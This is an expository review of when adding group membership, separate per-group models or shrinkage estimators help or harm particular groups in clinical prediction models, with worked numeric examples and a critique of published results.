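In one example, a feature perfectly predicts the outcome in two groups, but a positive value means a positive outcome in the majority and a negative outcome in the minority. A linear classifier without group membership follows the majority pattern and gets every minority case wrong. Adding group membership gives each group its own intercept, but both groups still share one slope, so no such classifier can be more than 50% accurate on both groups at once.

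Dwork and colleagues prove that the cost of coupling is at least 1/4 for three common classes of model: linear regression, measured by squared error, and linear separators (classifiers that compare a weighted sum with a threshold) and decision trees with a limited number of leaves, both measured by error rate. The result for regression extends to logistic regression and similar models. The proofs are in a longer version of the paper, *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning* (Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues, 2017).

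An example for the two linear classes has one 0/1 feature and two groups, also coded 0 and 1, with all four combinations equally common. The outcome is 1 when the feature and the group differ. The additive model of age and sex failed on the same pattern, with a second group attribute in place of the feature. A separate linear rule for each group is always right. A single linear separator must get at least one of the four combinations wrong, which is a quarter of the population. In linear regression, neither the feature nor the group has any linear relation to the outcome, so the best single model predicts 1/2 for everyone, with a squared error of 1/4.

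Decision trees are a less obvious case, because a tree can split on group membership and then treat the groups differently. But each split uses up part of the tree's limited size, and a tree with two leaves has only one split. In the four-combination example, a separate two-leaf tree for each group is always right, because it can split on the feature. A single two-leaf tree for both groups can split on the feature or the group but not both, and either way it is right only half the time.

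For trees with up to 2^s leaves, the proof uses s + 1 yes-or-no inputs, one of which is the group, and an outcome that is 1 when an odd number of those inputs are 1. A leaf reached without testing all s + 1 inputs is right only half the time. In a tree of this size, at least half the population ends up in such leaves, so the tree's error is at least 1/4.

### Another model could do better, but not necessarily the generic one

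A lemma in the same work shows that if the cost of coupling is φ, there is a population in which any model shared by all groups has a loss at least φ higher for some group than another model from the same class would. This is because separate models that reduce the average loss by φ must reduce at least one group's loss by φ or more.

This is different from claiming that a group does worse than it would with the generic model, because the better model in the lemma can be any member of the class, including one that is very inaccurate for every other group. In the six-point example, each of the three groups would do better with its own line than with the shared slope, but only B would do better with the generic line.

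In the example of the reversed feature, suppose the majority is 90% of the population and outcomes are evenly split in both groups. The generic classifier makes no errors on the majority and is wrong about everyone in the minority. With group membership, the model can keep its predictions for the majority and use a large intercept to predict "positive" for everyone in the minority, which is right half the time. The minority's accuracy rises by 50 percentage points and the majority's doesn't change, so the rationality condition holds. But a separate classifier for the minority would make no errors.

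The generic model normally belongs to the personalized class, since training can set the group weights to zero. If a group does worse on the training data under the personalized model than under the generic one, then at least one other model in the class fits that group better. Separate models would then reduce the total loss, so there is a cost of coupling. A high cost of coupling shows that a group may be doing worse than it would under the generic model, but a developer still has to train the generic model to find out.

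Dwork and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to recognize who was wearing a suit in pictures of people. Of the 506 people in suits, 462 were men. Among the ten women the shared classifier ranked highest, one wore a tuxedo, which is more typical of the men in the data. Adding sex as an input left those ten pictures unchanged. A separate intercept adds the same amount to every woman's score, so the women's order can change only if the shared weights change too. Separate classifiers replaced two of the ten pictures, but overall accuracy was 94.5% either way. The researchers present the experiment only as an anecdote.

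### Do more flexible models escape?

A decision tree of unlimited size has no cost of coupling for yes-or-no inputs, because it can ask about the group first and grow a complete tree under each answer. Neural networks can also represent different slopes cheaply. Take a linear model with slope −1 and an intercept for each group, and add one hidden unit that computes

max(0, x + 5 − 10(1 − z)),

where z is 1 for members of B and 0 for everyone else. For A and C the unit gives zero, because x is never above 4. For B it gives x + 5. Adding twice this amount changes B's slope from −1 to 1 and leaves the other groups alone, and a suitable intercept for B then makes all six predictions exact.

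A flexible class of models, if large enough, usually contains one that would serve every group. But Dwork and colleagues point out that similar lower bounds are possible for neural networks and forests of limited size. Training also has to find the better model. A group with 1% of the records contributes roughly 1% of the loss, so a procedure that stops early or penalizes complexity may never learn that group's separate pattern.

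Suriyakumar and colleagues also tested neural networks and random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. For both kinds of model, one-hot encoding gave at least one group a higher test error than the generic model did in six of seven clinical datasets. In the forests, the error of the worst-affected group rose by 0.2 to 4.4 points across those six datasets. The largest increase was in the sleep apnea data, even though the forest's overall error fell by 1.8 points there. The forests had 100 trees of up to 20 levels, so they were flexible enough to treat groups differently.

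The neural network results are weaker evidence. The networks had only two small hidden layers, and in one dataset the generic network misclassified more than 61% of patients, which is worse than tossing a coin. Some of the losses in both kinds of model may also be due to chance, since the test groups were often small.

Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026) used far more data in *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, which covered 376,211 visits to the emergency department of a Boston hospital. They trained a neural network to predict which patients the hospital would admit, once with race and once without, and repeated this 50 times to average out random variation in training. Overall accuracy was 76.8% with or without race. With race, the model predicted "not admitted" more often. It correctly identified 59.2% of admitted patients (its sensitivity),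 down from 61.3%, and 87.1% of the other patients, up from 85.9%.

Adding race to the model did not change overall accuracy, but it raised the average predicted chance of admission by 1.9 percentage points for White patients and lowered it by 3.1 points for Black patients and 5.0 points for Hispanic patients. Lower predictions tend to produce fewer false alarms but more missed admissions, and these can offset each other in a group's accuracy. Whether the change is an improvement depends on how the hospital uses the predictions. The model also predicts doctors' past admission decisions, so an accurate model may repeat their mistakes.

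Only a comparison with a generic model, which leaves out the group attribute, can show whether adding the attribute made predictions worse. Unequal errors between groups aren't enough. Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, trained four machine learning models to predict which patients would leave outpatient treatment for opioid addiction early. The models overestimated that risk for Black patients, and race was among the influential predictors. But a model without race could also overestimate the risk if its other features are related to race.

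Cornelis and colleagues added age band and race to deep learning models of how long intensive care patients stay in hospital, and the effect depended on what the model predicted. When it predicted whether the stay would exceed three days, the error rate fell for both White groups but rose by 0.3 percentage points for older non-White patients and by 2.2 points for younger ones. The larger increase is about 15 more wrong predictions among 696 patients, and the researchers calculated that their data could not show whether such differences are real. When the model predicted the length of stay itself, predictions improved for all four groups, with the largest improvements for the two non-White groups.

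None of these comparisons separates a shared pattern from other possible causes. A researcher could do so by also fitting a separate model to each group and comparing errors on the training data. If the flexible model does worse than the generic one for a group on those data, and the group's separate model does better, the flexible model has failed to learn something in the group's data. If the flexible model does worse only on new patients, the more likely cause is too little data.

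Separate intercepts may be enough when groups differ mainly in level. Lung function models seem closer to this case. *Disentangling Proxies of Demographic Adjustments in Clinical Equations* (2025) compares models with and without race in UK Biobank, a large British health study. In a model that included height, adding race reduced the average size of the error by 47.4% for Black people. The reductions for White people were between 0.1% and 3.0%, so predictions improved for both groups. The reduction for Black people fell to 24.8% when the models also included sitting height, waist circumference and immigration status, which suggests that race was partly a proxy for differences that these variables measure more directly.

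## Choosing features and losses by overall error

Developers decide which features to include, how complex the model can be, when to stop training and what quantity to minimize. When they make these choices for the whole population, a group can lose accuracy even when a model that suits every group is available.

### One question for a hundred people

Suppose a rule can use only one yes-or-no question. The 100 people below belong to two groups, and x is the answer to one question about each person, such as whether a test found an infection.

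| Group | x | People | Outcome | Errors if the rule uses x | Errors if the rule uses the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 45 | positive | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 15 | positive | 15 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 14 | positive | 0 | 14 |
| B | 0 | 26 | negative | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone | | 100 | | 15 | 14 |

Without group membership, the best rule predicts "positive" when x is 1 and "negative" when x is 0. It makes 15 errors, all in A. When group membership is available, the rule can use it instead of x and predict "positive" for everyone in A and "negative" for everyone in B. This new rule makes 14 errors, all in B, and is chosen because it makes one fewer error overall. A's error rate falls from 25% to 0, and B's rises from 0 to 35%.

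A rule with both questions, "positive if x is 1 or the person belongs to A", makes no errors. The harm therefore comes from limiting the rule to one question and choosing that question by a criterion that treats errors in A and B alike. A small change in the data would also prevent it. If 16 members of B had x = 1 instead of 14, the group question would produce 16 errors, training would keep x, and neither group would lose accuracy.

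Rationality fails for B, but envy-freeness holds, because A's predictions would give B 26 errors instead of 14.

A developer could instead pick the rule whose worst-served group has the lowest error rate. Here that would keep B's error from rising, since the worst rate is 25% with x and 35% with the group question. It wouldn't always do so, because worst-group error doesn't account for how well B did under the generic model. If B had 66 negative members instead of 26, the group question would misclassify 14 of B's 80 members, or 17.5%. That is lower than A's 25% with x, so overall error and worst-group error would both favor the group question, even though B's error would still rise from zero.

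### Penalties, stopping rules and tuning

Few developers limit themselves to one question, but Suriyakumar and colleagues point out that developers make a similar choice when they set a regularization penalty. This penalty discourages complicated models, to avoid overfitting or to keep the number of features small.

A simple sparsity penalty adds a fixed charge for each feature in the model. To see it do harm, change group B so that 4 members have x = 1 and are positive, while 36 have x = 0 and are negative. Leave A as it was, and allow any number of questions at a charge of 5 errors each. The generic rule still uses x, at a cost of 15 errors plus 5. Once group membership is available, the costs are:

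- x alone: 15 + 5 = 20
- the group alone: 4 + 5 = 9
- both questions: 0 + 10 = 10

Training picks a rule that uses only group membership, and B's errors rise from 0 to 4. This time the model class contained a perfect rule, but the penalty kept training from choosing it. Once the rule uses group membership, adding x would correct only 4 more errors, which is less than the penalty of 5 for including it. The same penalty would do no harm in the original example, where x would correct 14 errors.

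Tree depth works in much the same way. The depth of a decision tree is the largest number of questions it can use for one person, so the one-question rule is a tree of depth one. Adding a level that only a small group needs reduces the overall error only slightly.

Early stopping can also leave a model less accurate for a small group than it could be. Many methods improve a model in small steps, and developers stop when the error on held-out data no longer falls. Another hundred steps might lower the error by 3 points for a group with 5% of the people but raise it by 0.2 points for everyone else through overfitting. The overall error would then rise by 0.95 × 0.2 − 0.05 × 3 = 0.04 points, so the developer would stop before taking those steps.

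Developers often choose the penalty, the depth and the stopping point by cross-validation. They divide the training data into, say, five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been used for testing. Then they keep the setting with the lowest average error. This guards well against overfitting, but the average still weights each group by its size.

A group loses accuracy from personalization here because adding group membership changes which features or settings are chosen, as it did in both examples above. A setting that suits the group badly is not enough by itself, because the generic model is tuned the same way and could end up with the same setting.

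An experiment with image classes instead of groups of people suggests that separate settings can help. *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) studied training on randomly cropped copies of images. Allowing crops as small as 8% of the picture gave high average accuracy, but 50 classes did best with a minimum of 60%, which reduced average accuracy considerably. Turning off cropping for only the affected classes made their accuracy worse. Adjusting the cropping strength for the ten classes that the model had begun to predict wrongly most often raised accuracy on the affected classes from 52.3% to 55.5%.

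Tuning models on average performance remains common. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) tuned XGBoost and CatBoost, two popular tree-based methods, on average log-loss, which measures how good the predicted probabilities are. It used worst-group accuracy to tune the methods designed to protect groups. Because the criteria differed, part of any advantage for the protective methods may come from the tuning.

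### Selecting on the worst group

Several studies trained models in the same way and then selected among them by different criteria. The groups in these studies often combine the outcome with a background trait, such as water birds photographed on land, and most of the models don't receive the group as an input. The results show how much the selection criterion matters, but not how much a group gains or loses from personalization.

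*Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021) reports an experiment on film reviews with a deliberately planted misleading cue. Accuracy on the worst group was 0% when the researchers used average error to decide when to stop training, and 25.2% (plus or minus 13 points) when they used a rule designed to guard against the worst case. The choice between the two criteria made less difference when they were used to select other settings.

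*Just Train Twice* (2021) also found that tuning for average accuracy sharply lowered worst-group accuracy on two image datasets. This tuning typically led to weaker penalties and longer training. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) likewise found that, for three of its methods, worst-group accuracy peaked early in training and then declined. In the early-stopping example above, by contrast, tuning for the average stopped training too soon for the small group. So no general rule, such as "train longer", protects small groups.

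More recent results are mixed. In *Stylized Meta-Album*, Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025) built image datasets in which each group is one combination of subject and artistic style. They trained models with a method that discards images from the larger groups until all groups are the same size. They then selected settings by average accuracy, by the accuracy of the worst group, or by the average accuracy of the worst three groups. The table summarizes worst-group accuracy on test images across six datasets, with selection by average accuracy as the baseline. Each result is an average over 50 runs.

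| Number of groups | Worst-group selection did better | Mean difference (points) | Worst-three selection did better | Mean difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 of 6 datasets | +1.5 | 5 of 6 datasets | +1.8 |
| 16 | 3 of 6 datasets | −1.2 | 3 of 6 datasets | +0.6 |
| 64 | 2 of 6 datasets | −0.5 | 6 of 6 datasets | +3.5 |

Selecting on the worst group's accuracy helped with four groups but not with more, even though the test used the same measure. Many of the individual differences are small compared with their standard errors, which reach 5 points. The comparison probably understates the harm from selecting on average accuracy. The validation data contained equal numbers from every group, so the average gave a rare group as much weight as a common one. In a clinic's records, a group with 5% of the patients would have 5% of the weight.

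Selecting a model by its accuracy on the worst group can fail to improve that accuracy because the estimate is noisy. With 1,000 validation cases and a true error rate of 20%, the overall estimate has a standard error of about 1.3 points. For a group of 50, it is 5.7 points. Taking the minimum across groups adds to the problem, as Mussard and colleagues also explain. If every group had a true accuracy of 80% and each estimate had a standard error of 5 points, the lowest of four estimates would average about 75%, and the lowest of 64 about 68%. A developer who compares many settings this way may simply pick the one whose lowest estimate was least reduced by chance.

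Zhang, Hsu and Balakrishnan (2026) tested this with simulated data in *Shaky Prepend*. Several of their methods start with one prediction rule for everybody, then replace it, group by group, wherever a replacement reduces the loss by more than a set tolerance. They arranged the groups so that total loss and worst-group loss would conflict as tuning criteria. One correction lowers the total loss but can spoil predictions for the smallest group, which overlaps with the group being corrected. Tuning on total loss tends to allow that correction, while tuning on worst-group loss tends to block it.

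Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment 20 times with 26,000 training points and 20 times with 260. With 26,000 points, tuning on either worst-group loss or total loss improved the loss it targeted. With 260, tuning on worst-group loss became unreliable, and for one method, which makes random choices as it predicts, it produced a higher worst-group loss than tuning on total loss did. They recommend tuning for the measure that matters if there is enough validation data, and for total loss otherwise. This advice is reasonable, but it means using the criterion that protects small groups least when data about them are scarce.

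Tuning a model on a weighted mix of overall and worst-group accuracy doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *M²FGB* (2025) tuned tree-based models this way, but the smallest group in each dataset had so few members that the tuning overfitted the validation data. This made it hard to get good fairness scores on test data.

Averaging over groups looks more promising. *Joint Fairness Model with Applications to Risk Predictions for Under-represented Populations* (2021) compared criteria for choosing penalties by five-fold cross-validation in simulated data. Averaging the groups' separate scores gave better settings than computing one score over all patients. Averaging gives small and large groups equal weight but doesn't depend entirely on whichever group happens to look worst. When group sizes were unequal, a harmonic mean, which gives low scores more influence, was more robust than an ordinary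 mean.

Developers who lack group labels can also select the model with the highest accuracy on its worst-predicted outcome class. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, trained over 10,000 models with 20 methods on 12 datasets and found that this worked surprisingly well. But it would fail in the one-question example. All the errors there are positive cases, 15 of 74 with x and 14 of 74 with the group question, so developers using this criterion would also pick the rule that harms B.

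### Two tests and a mistaken example

Suriyakumar and colleagues illustrate selection on overall error with an example of their own, their Example 2. A model may use one of two yes-or-no features, x₁ or x₂, which could be the results of competing diagnostic tests. The generic model predicts "positive" for everyone, whichever feature it has. These are the error counts from their table:

| Group | People | Generic errors | Personalized errors with x₁ | Personalized errors with x₂ |
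|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| B | 75 | 20 | 5 | 20 |
| Everyone | 135 | 40 | 25 | 30 |

The text around the table doesn't match it. The table has 75 members in B and 135 people in total, but the text gives B 90 members, which implies a total of 150. In the table, x₁ has the lower total error, 25, and benefits B, the larger group. According to the text, however, minimizing overall error benefits A, "the majority group".

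More seriously, the example doesn't show a fair use violation. The text describes a violation for A if the model uses x₁ and for B if it uses x₂. But in each case that group's errors stay at 20, and the rationality condition allows a gain of zero. Envy-freeness also holds. With x₁, for example, A would have 40 errors instead of 20 if it received B's predictions.

The table also has two smaller mistakes. For members of A with both features equal to 0, it shows a "positive" prediction under x₂, but the ten errors beside it are possible only if the prediction is "negative". The predictions for x₁ rise with x₁ in one group and fall in the other, which a linear model with one-hot encoding cannot produce. This second mistake does not affect the error counts, because predicting "positive" for everyone in A gives the same 20 errors.

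The example still shows that a single model can leave one group without any benefit, whichever feature the developer picks. With x₁, the members of A reveal their group and get nothing in return, which matters if the group attribute is something like HIV status. Choosing the feature that minimizes the highest group error rate only changes which group misses out. That rate is 33% with x₁ and 27% with x₂, so the developer would pick x₂, and the model would make five more errors overall and leave B with no gain.

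A richer model, with both features and separate weights for each group, would make no errors here. Even without one, using x₂ for A and x₁ for B would leave 15 errors and benefit both groups.

### Ten numbers and a surrogate loss

So far, every drop in a group's accuracy has involved a limit or a penalty on what the model could use. A surrogate loss can reduce a group's accuracy without either. Suppose groups A and B have five people each, and the outcome is the number of days each person spends in hospital. Everyone in A spends 0 days. In B, four people spend 0 days and one spends 10.

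There are no other features, so the generic model predicts one number for everybody and the personalized model predicts one number for each group. Training minimizes squared error, so each number is the average outcome of the people it covers. The generic prediction is 1, and the personalized predictions are 0 for A and 2 for B.

| Group | Squared error, generic | Squared error, personalized | Absolute error, generic | Absolute error, personalized |
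|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 85 | 80 | 13 | 16 |
| Everyone | 90 | 80 | 18 | 16 |

Squared error falls for both groups, as the guarantee for training data requires. But if people care about how many days the prediction is off, the relevant measure is absolute error. Total absolute error falls from 18 days to 16, while B's rises from 13 to 16. B's can rise even though the model can fit each group separately, because the model is fitted to minimize squared error.

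The arithmetic for B is short. If the prediction is c, somewhere between 0 and 10, the absolute error is

4c + (10 − c) = 10 + 3c.

Raising c by one day makes the prediction worse for four people and better for one. But the squared error, 4c² + (10 − c)², is lowest at c = 2 because squaring gives the one large error so much weight. Under the generic model, A's zeros lowered the prediction to 1, which was closer to the correct value for most members of B. B had benefited by accident from sharing a model with A, much as the middle group did in the six-point example.

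More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the predictions would still be 1, 0 and 2 with a thousand copies of each person. A different outlier wouldn't remove the harm either, since replacing 10 with 100 multiplies every absolute error by ten. Minimizing absolute error directly would help. The best prediction is then the median, which is 0 for everybody with or without group membership, so personalization neither helps nor harms, and B's error is 10 either way.

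Suriyakumar and colleagues give a similar example for classification, with two features, two groups and an outlier in group B. They train a support vector machine, which separates positive from negative cases with a straight line. Training minimizes the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − s), where s is a case's score, positive on the correct side of the line and negative on the wrong side. The personalized model makes more errors on B than the generic one. Minimizing the number of errors directly would avoid this. They designed the example so that misspecification isn't the cause.

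The hinge loss has the same weakness as squared error, although it grows more slowly. A case with a score of −9 has a loss of 10. Suppose that moving the line raises this score to −5, which reduces its loss by 4, but lowers the scores of three correct cases with zero loss to −0.2, which adds 1.2 each. The total loss falls by 0.4, even though the outlier is still on the wrong side and the model makes three more errors.

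To judge whether a group is worse off, Suriyakumar and colleagues recommend using the error rate where people need accurate yes-or-no answers, and calibration error where they need reliable risk estimates. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 20% of the patients it gives a 20% risk turn out to have the disease. The two measures can lead a developer to opposite conclusions. In the researchers' sleep apnea test, intersectional encoding slightly raised the overall error rate but lowered calibration error by 0.6 points.

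### When a richer model is not enough

In the one-question example, allowing a second question removes the harm, even if the developer still minimizes overall error. In the ten-number example, a more flexible model does not help, because minimizing squared error gives B a prediction of 2 as long as all its members have the same feature values. Adding a feature that identified the person with the long stay would help.

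The sparsity example belongs with the second kind of problem, although it looks like the first. The perfect rule was already in the class, so adding more candidates would not help. Lowering the penalty per feature from 5 errors to 3 would change the result, because the rule using both questions would then total 6 and the rule using group alone would total 7. A developer who has made a model more flexible and still finds it less accurate for a group on the training data should therefore check the penalties and stopping rules, and then the loss function.

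Changing the selection criterion is usually the easier step, since the candidate models already exist. The developer can discard every candidate that does worse than the generic model for any group, then choose the one with the lowest overall error from the rest. In the one-question example, this keeps x. Like worst-group selection, this method requires enough real data from each group to distinguish worse performance from chance.

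Changing the loss requires retraining the model, and the new loss has to suit the purpose. A model that minimizes absolute error predicts 0 days for all ten people, which is as close as possible for most of them but useless to a hospital planning beds. The squared-error model correctly predicts a total of 10 days for B and none for A. B's personalized prediction is therefore better for bed planning than the generic model's, which assigns half of B's 10 days to A.

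## A separate model for each group, tested on six clinical datasets

In the six-point example, the shared slope raised group B's error, and fitting a separate line to each group fixed this. Decoupling does the same with whole models. It trains a separate model for each group, so no group has to use weights that suit another.

But each separate model has less data to learn from, and the guarantee for training data doesn't extend to new patients. In the sleep apnea data, a generic model learns from about 900 patients, while a separate model for women under 30 learns from about 40.

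### When a group's own data make its predictions worse

The simplest kind of prediction is one number for everybody in a group, such as the average length of a hospital stay. The generic model predicts the population average μ, and we assume there are enough data to know μ exactly. The group's true average is μ + d. The developer estimates it from the group's own records and gets μ + d + e, where e is a random error with mean zero and variance v. This variance is larger for smaller groups.

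The personalized model can use the whole estimated difference, d + e, or only a fraction c of it. It predicts μ + c(d + e), which misses the group's true average by ce − (1 − c)d. Squaring this and averaging over e removes the cross term and leaves an expected squared error of

c²v + (1 − c)²d².

The generic model misses by d, so its squared error is d². (People also vary around their group's average, but that adds the same amount to both errors.) The group therefore expects to do worse with the personalized model when c²v > d² − (1 − c)²d². The right-hand side equals c(2 − c)d², so the condition is

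d² < cv / (2 − c).

A separate model uses the whole estimated difference, so c is 1 and the condition becomes d² < v. Predictions for the group become less accurate if the group differs from the population by less than the typical error in estimating that difference.

Suppose v is 0.04 and d is 0.1. If outcomes within the group have a variance of 1, the group has 25 people, because 1/25 = 0.04.

| Fraction used (c) | Expected squared error | Gain | Group gains only if d is above |
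|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (generic model) | 0.0100 | 0 | |
| 0.2 | 0.0080 | 0.0020 | 0.067 |
| 0.5 | 0.0125 | −0.0025 | 0.115 |
| 1 (separate model) | 0.0400 | −0.0300 | 0.200 |

The separate model has four times the error of the generic one. Using half of the estimated difference removes most of the harm, but the result is still less accurate than the generic model because d² = 0.01 is below the threshold of 0.0133. The best fraction is d²/(d² + v), or 0.2 here, and any fraction between 0 and 0.4 is more accurate than the generic model. But the developer needs to know d to calculate the best fraction, and 25 people are too few to estimate d accurately.

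More data would solve the problem. A separate model starts to help once this group has more than 100 people, and with c = 0.5 the group needs only 34.

Overall error can fall even when one group's error rises. Say another group in the same large population has 1,000 people and also differs from the average by 0.1. Its v is 0.001, so a separate model cuts its squared error from 0.01 to 0.001. Averaged over all 1,025 people, squared error falls by about 0.008, even though it rises for the group of 25.

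Models with many weights need even more data. In least-squares regression, estimating k weights from n people adds at least k/n times the noise variance to the average squared error on new people, even when the true relationship is linear. With 26 features, a constant and 40 people, the added error is at least 27/40, or about 0.68, times the noise variance. A group would have to differ greatly from the others for a separate model to make up for that added error.

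### Using only part of the difference

Choosing a fraction between 0 and 1 is an old idea in statistics. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) describes partial pooling as combining each unit's own data with the estimated distribution of the whole population. For the one-number problem, suppose that the true differences between groups and population average zero and have variance τ². The fraction with the lowest expected error across groups is then

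c = τ² / (τ² + v).

If τ² is 0.04, the same as v, then c is 0.5. Partial pooling then has an average squared error across groups of 0.02, half the 0.04 under either the generic model or separate models. The group with d = 0.1 still does slightly worse than under the generic model, because c suits typical groups and this group is closer to the population average than they are. Choosing features by overall error causes the same problem, since it also applies one criterion to everybody.

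In practice τ² is unknown too. The James–Stein estimator gets around this by estimating the fraction from the data. Morris and Lysy (2012) recount how Charles Stein "stunned the statistical world" by proving that sample averages are not the best way to estimate three or more population averages at once. Another estimator has a lower expected total squared error whatever the true averages are, provided that the observations are independent and normally distributed. Stein and Willard James then gave a specific one. It pulls k sample averages towards a common value, using

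c = 1 − (k − 2)v / S,

where S is the sum of the squared distances between the sample averages and that value. The more scattered the averages are, the less the estimator moves them.

The theorem concerns the total error across all the averages. In *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, Efron and Morris (1975) warn that the expected squared error for a single average far from the rest can rise to about k/4 times the error from using that average's own data. Rationality instead uses the generic model as the baseline. Shrinkage can be less accurate than the generic model for a group near the population average, and less accurate than a separate model for a group far from it.

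Efron and Morris tested the James–Stein estimator on 18 baseball players. They used each player's first 45 turns at bat in 1970 to predict his batting average (the share of turns that produce a hit) for the rest of the season. On a scale that gives every player a noise variance of 1, the total squared error was 17.56 using each player's own early average and 5.01 using James–Stein, which kept about a fifth of each player's difference from the mean.

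If each player counts as a group, the generic model predicts the average of all 18 players, .265, for everyone. Efron and Morris don't report this model's error, but the total calculated from their figures is about 5.66. So nearly all of the improvement came from giving little weight to individual players' early results. For half of the players, the overall average was closer to the truth than the James–Stein estimate.

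To protect unusual players, Efron and Morris limit how far the estimator may move any average away from that player's own data. In one version, the limit is 0.68 standard errors. The worst possible expected error for a single player falls from 4.60 times that of the player's own average to 1.52 times, and the method keeps 80% of the savings in total error. Two players show how differently this can turn out:

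| Player | First 45 turns | Average of all 18 | James–Stein | With the limit | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | .400 | .265 | .290 | .351 | .346 |
| Munson | .178 | .265 | .244 | .218 | .316 |

Efron and Morris included Clemente because he was an unusually good hitter, and the limit makes his prediction almost exactly right. Munson had merely started badly. The limit keeps his prediction closer to that bad start, which increases an error that was already the largest in the experiment. The generic prediction would have been best for him. The limit guards against doing much worse than a prediction from a player's own data, but it can make a violation of rationality larger.

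### Borrowing data in models with many features

When there are many features, a developer can train a group's model on other groups' records too, but give those records a lower weight. Dwork and colleagues give the group's own records a weight of 1 and all other records a weight of θ. Setting θ to 0 gives a separate model, and setting it to 1 gives the generic model. They choose θ for each group by cross-validation.

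They tried this with linear regression on more than 40 public datasets, with an arbitrary yes-or-no feature standing in for group membership. Without borrowing data from other groups, separate regressions did significantly worse on a number of datasets than a single regression with group as an input. Each group had at least 100 records and no dataset had more than 20 features, so the groups were not especially small by clinical standards.

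Smolyak, Paulson and Bjarnadóttir (2024), in *Maximizing Predictive Performance for Small Subgroups*, simulated data with 30 features for a group of 300 and a group of 100. Only ten features affected the outcome, and three of those had weights three times as large in the small group. Separate models predicted well for the large group but poorly for the small one, which had too little data. A single model with a dummy variable for the group also did poorly on the small group, because it could not give those three features a different weight in each group.

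Smolyak and colleagues' own method starts from the large group's weights and penalizes the small group's departures from them. Each group has its own penalty and counts equally in training. This method had the lowest error for the small group, slightly lower than an earlier method that penalizes differences between the groups' weights. Its advantage over the simpler models mostly disappeared when both groups had the same weights. Smolyak and colleagues tuned every method for the small group and didn't include a generic model, so their results can help a developer choose a personalization method but not decide whether to personalize at all.

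### Results on six clinical datasets

Suriyakumar and colleagues used six datasets to compare a separate model for each group with simpler ways of using group membership. One dataset covers sleep apnea, one covers heart disease, two cover the survival of intensive care patients, and two cover survival after cardiogenic shock, in which the heart can't supply enough blood to vital organs. The groups combine age and sex, except in the SAPS data on intensive care, where they combine age and HIV status.

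For each dataset, the researchers trained nine personalized models, using logistic regression, random forests and neural networks, each once with one-hot encoding, once with intersectional encoding and once with decoupling. They measured error rate, AUC and calibration error on test data. For logistic regression with one-hot encoding, which they call the standard configuration for clinical models, they report statistically significant fair use violations in error rate on four of the six datasets, and in AUC and calibration error on five each.

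Their results also show how little the standard configuration achieved overall. The table gives gains in test error for logistic regression, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Records | Groups | One-hot, overall | Decoupled, overall | Decoupled, best group | Decoupled, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep apnea | 1,152 | 6 | −1.0 | 7.0 | 21.7 | −7.8 |
| Cardiogenic shock (eICU) | 1,341 | 4 | −0.4 | −0.9 | 13.0 | −8.6 |
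| Cardiogenic shock (MIMIC) | 5,289 | 4 | 0.3 | 2.2 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Heart disease | 181 | 4 | −1.3 | 2.6 | 10.6 | −8.4 |
| Intensive care (MIMIC) | 25,366 | 6 | −0.2 | 3.2 | 20.8 | −0.6 |
| Intensive care (SAPS) | 7,797 | 4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 3.5 | −23.3 |

One-hot encoding lowered the overall test error on only one dataset, by 0.3 points. The usual trade-off, in which some groups lose accuracy but the average improves, therefore hardly arose.

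Decoupling lowered the overall error on five of the six datasets, which suggests that the shared weights had been reducing accuracy. But on four datasets, at least one group lost 7.8 points or more. The total number of records is a poor guide to this risk, since the SAPS data had the second-most records and the largest loss.

That 23.3-point loss is hard to see in the overall error, which fell by 0.4 points. No group in the SAPS data gained more than 3.5 points, so the overall error could have fallen that much only if the group that lost 23.3 made up at most about 12% of the test patients. A separate model for this dataset has to estimate weights for 36 features, and a small group has too few patients to estimate that many reliably.

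In their discussion, Suriyakumar and colleagues report a smaller loss for the same models, a 10% increase in error for HIV-positive patients over 30. This doesn't match the 23.3-point loss, whether 10% means ten points or a tenth of the earlier error rate. They don't name the group that lost 23.3 points. Either it was a different group, perhaps younger HIV-positive patients, or one of the figures is wrong.

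Decoupling did less well on calibration. With logistic regression, separate models raised the overall calibration error on all six datasets, by 0.3 to 6.3 points. Too little data would explain this, since a model with many weights and few patients tends to give probabilities that are too close to 0 or 1. Such a model can still classify most patients correctly at a 50% cut-off. On these data, a hospital might therefore prefer separate models for yes-or-no answers but not for showing doctors the estimated risk.

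Random forests did better with decoupling. The overall error fell on five of the six datasets, and on four no group did worse than under the generic forest. But in the heart disease data, one group's error rose by 18.6 points. Neural networks did worst on the sleep apnea data, where decoupling raised the overall error by 8.1 points and one group's error by 50.5.

No method of personalizing reliably avoided violations. In the eICU data, for example, logistic regression with one-hot encoding harmed older men. Switching to intersectional encoding removed that violation but created one for older women. Suriyakumar and colleagues conclude that the most reliable way to avoid a violation is to check for one, which seems right because results on one dataset do little to predict results on another.

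### How far to trust these figures

Suriyakumar and colleagues also count the groups with significant gains and the groups with significant violations, but some groups are counted as both. For sleep apnea with one-hot encoding, they list six gains and four violations among six groups, even though the best gain was 0.0 points. In the larger intensive care dataset, separate models improved AUC by at least 0.011 for every group, yet they list six gains and six violations. The hypotheses printed for the significance test are also the reverse of those described in the explanation beside them.

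With one-hot encoding, the counts also show at least one violation in error rate on five datasets, but the reported total is four. The sizes of the gains are more reliable than the counts.

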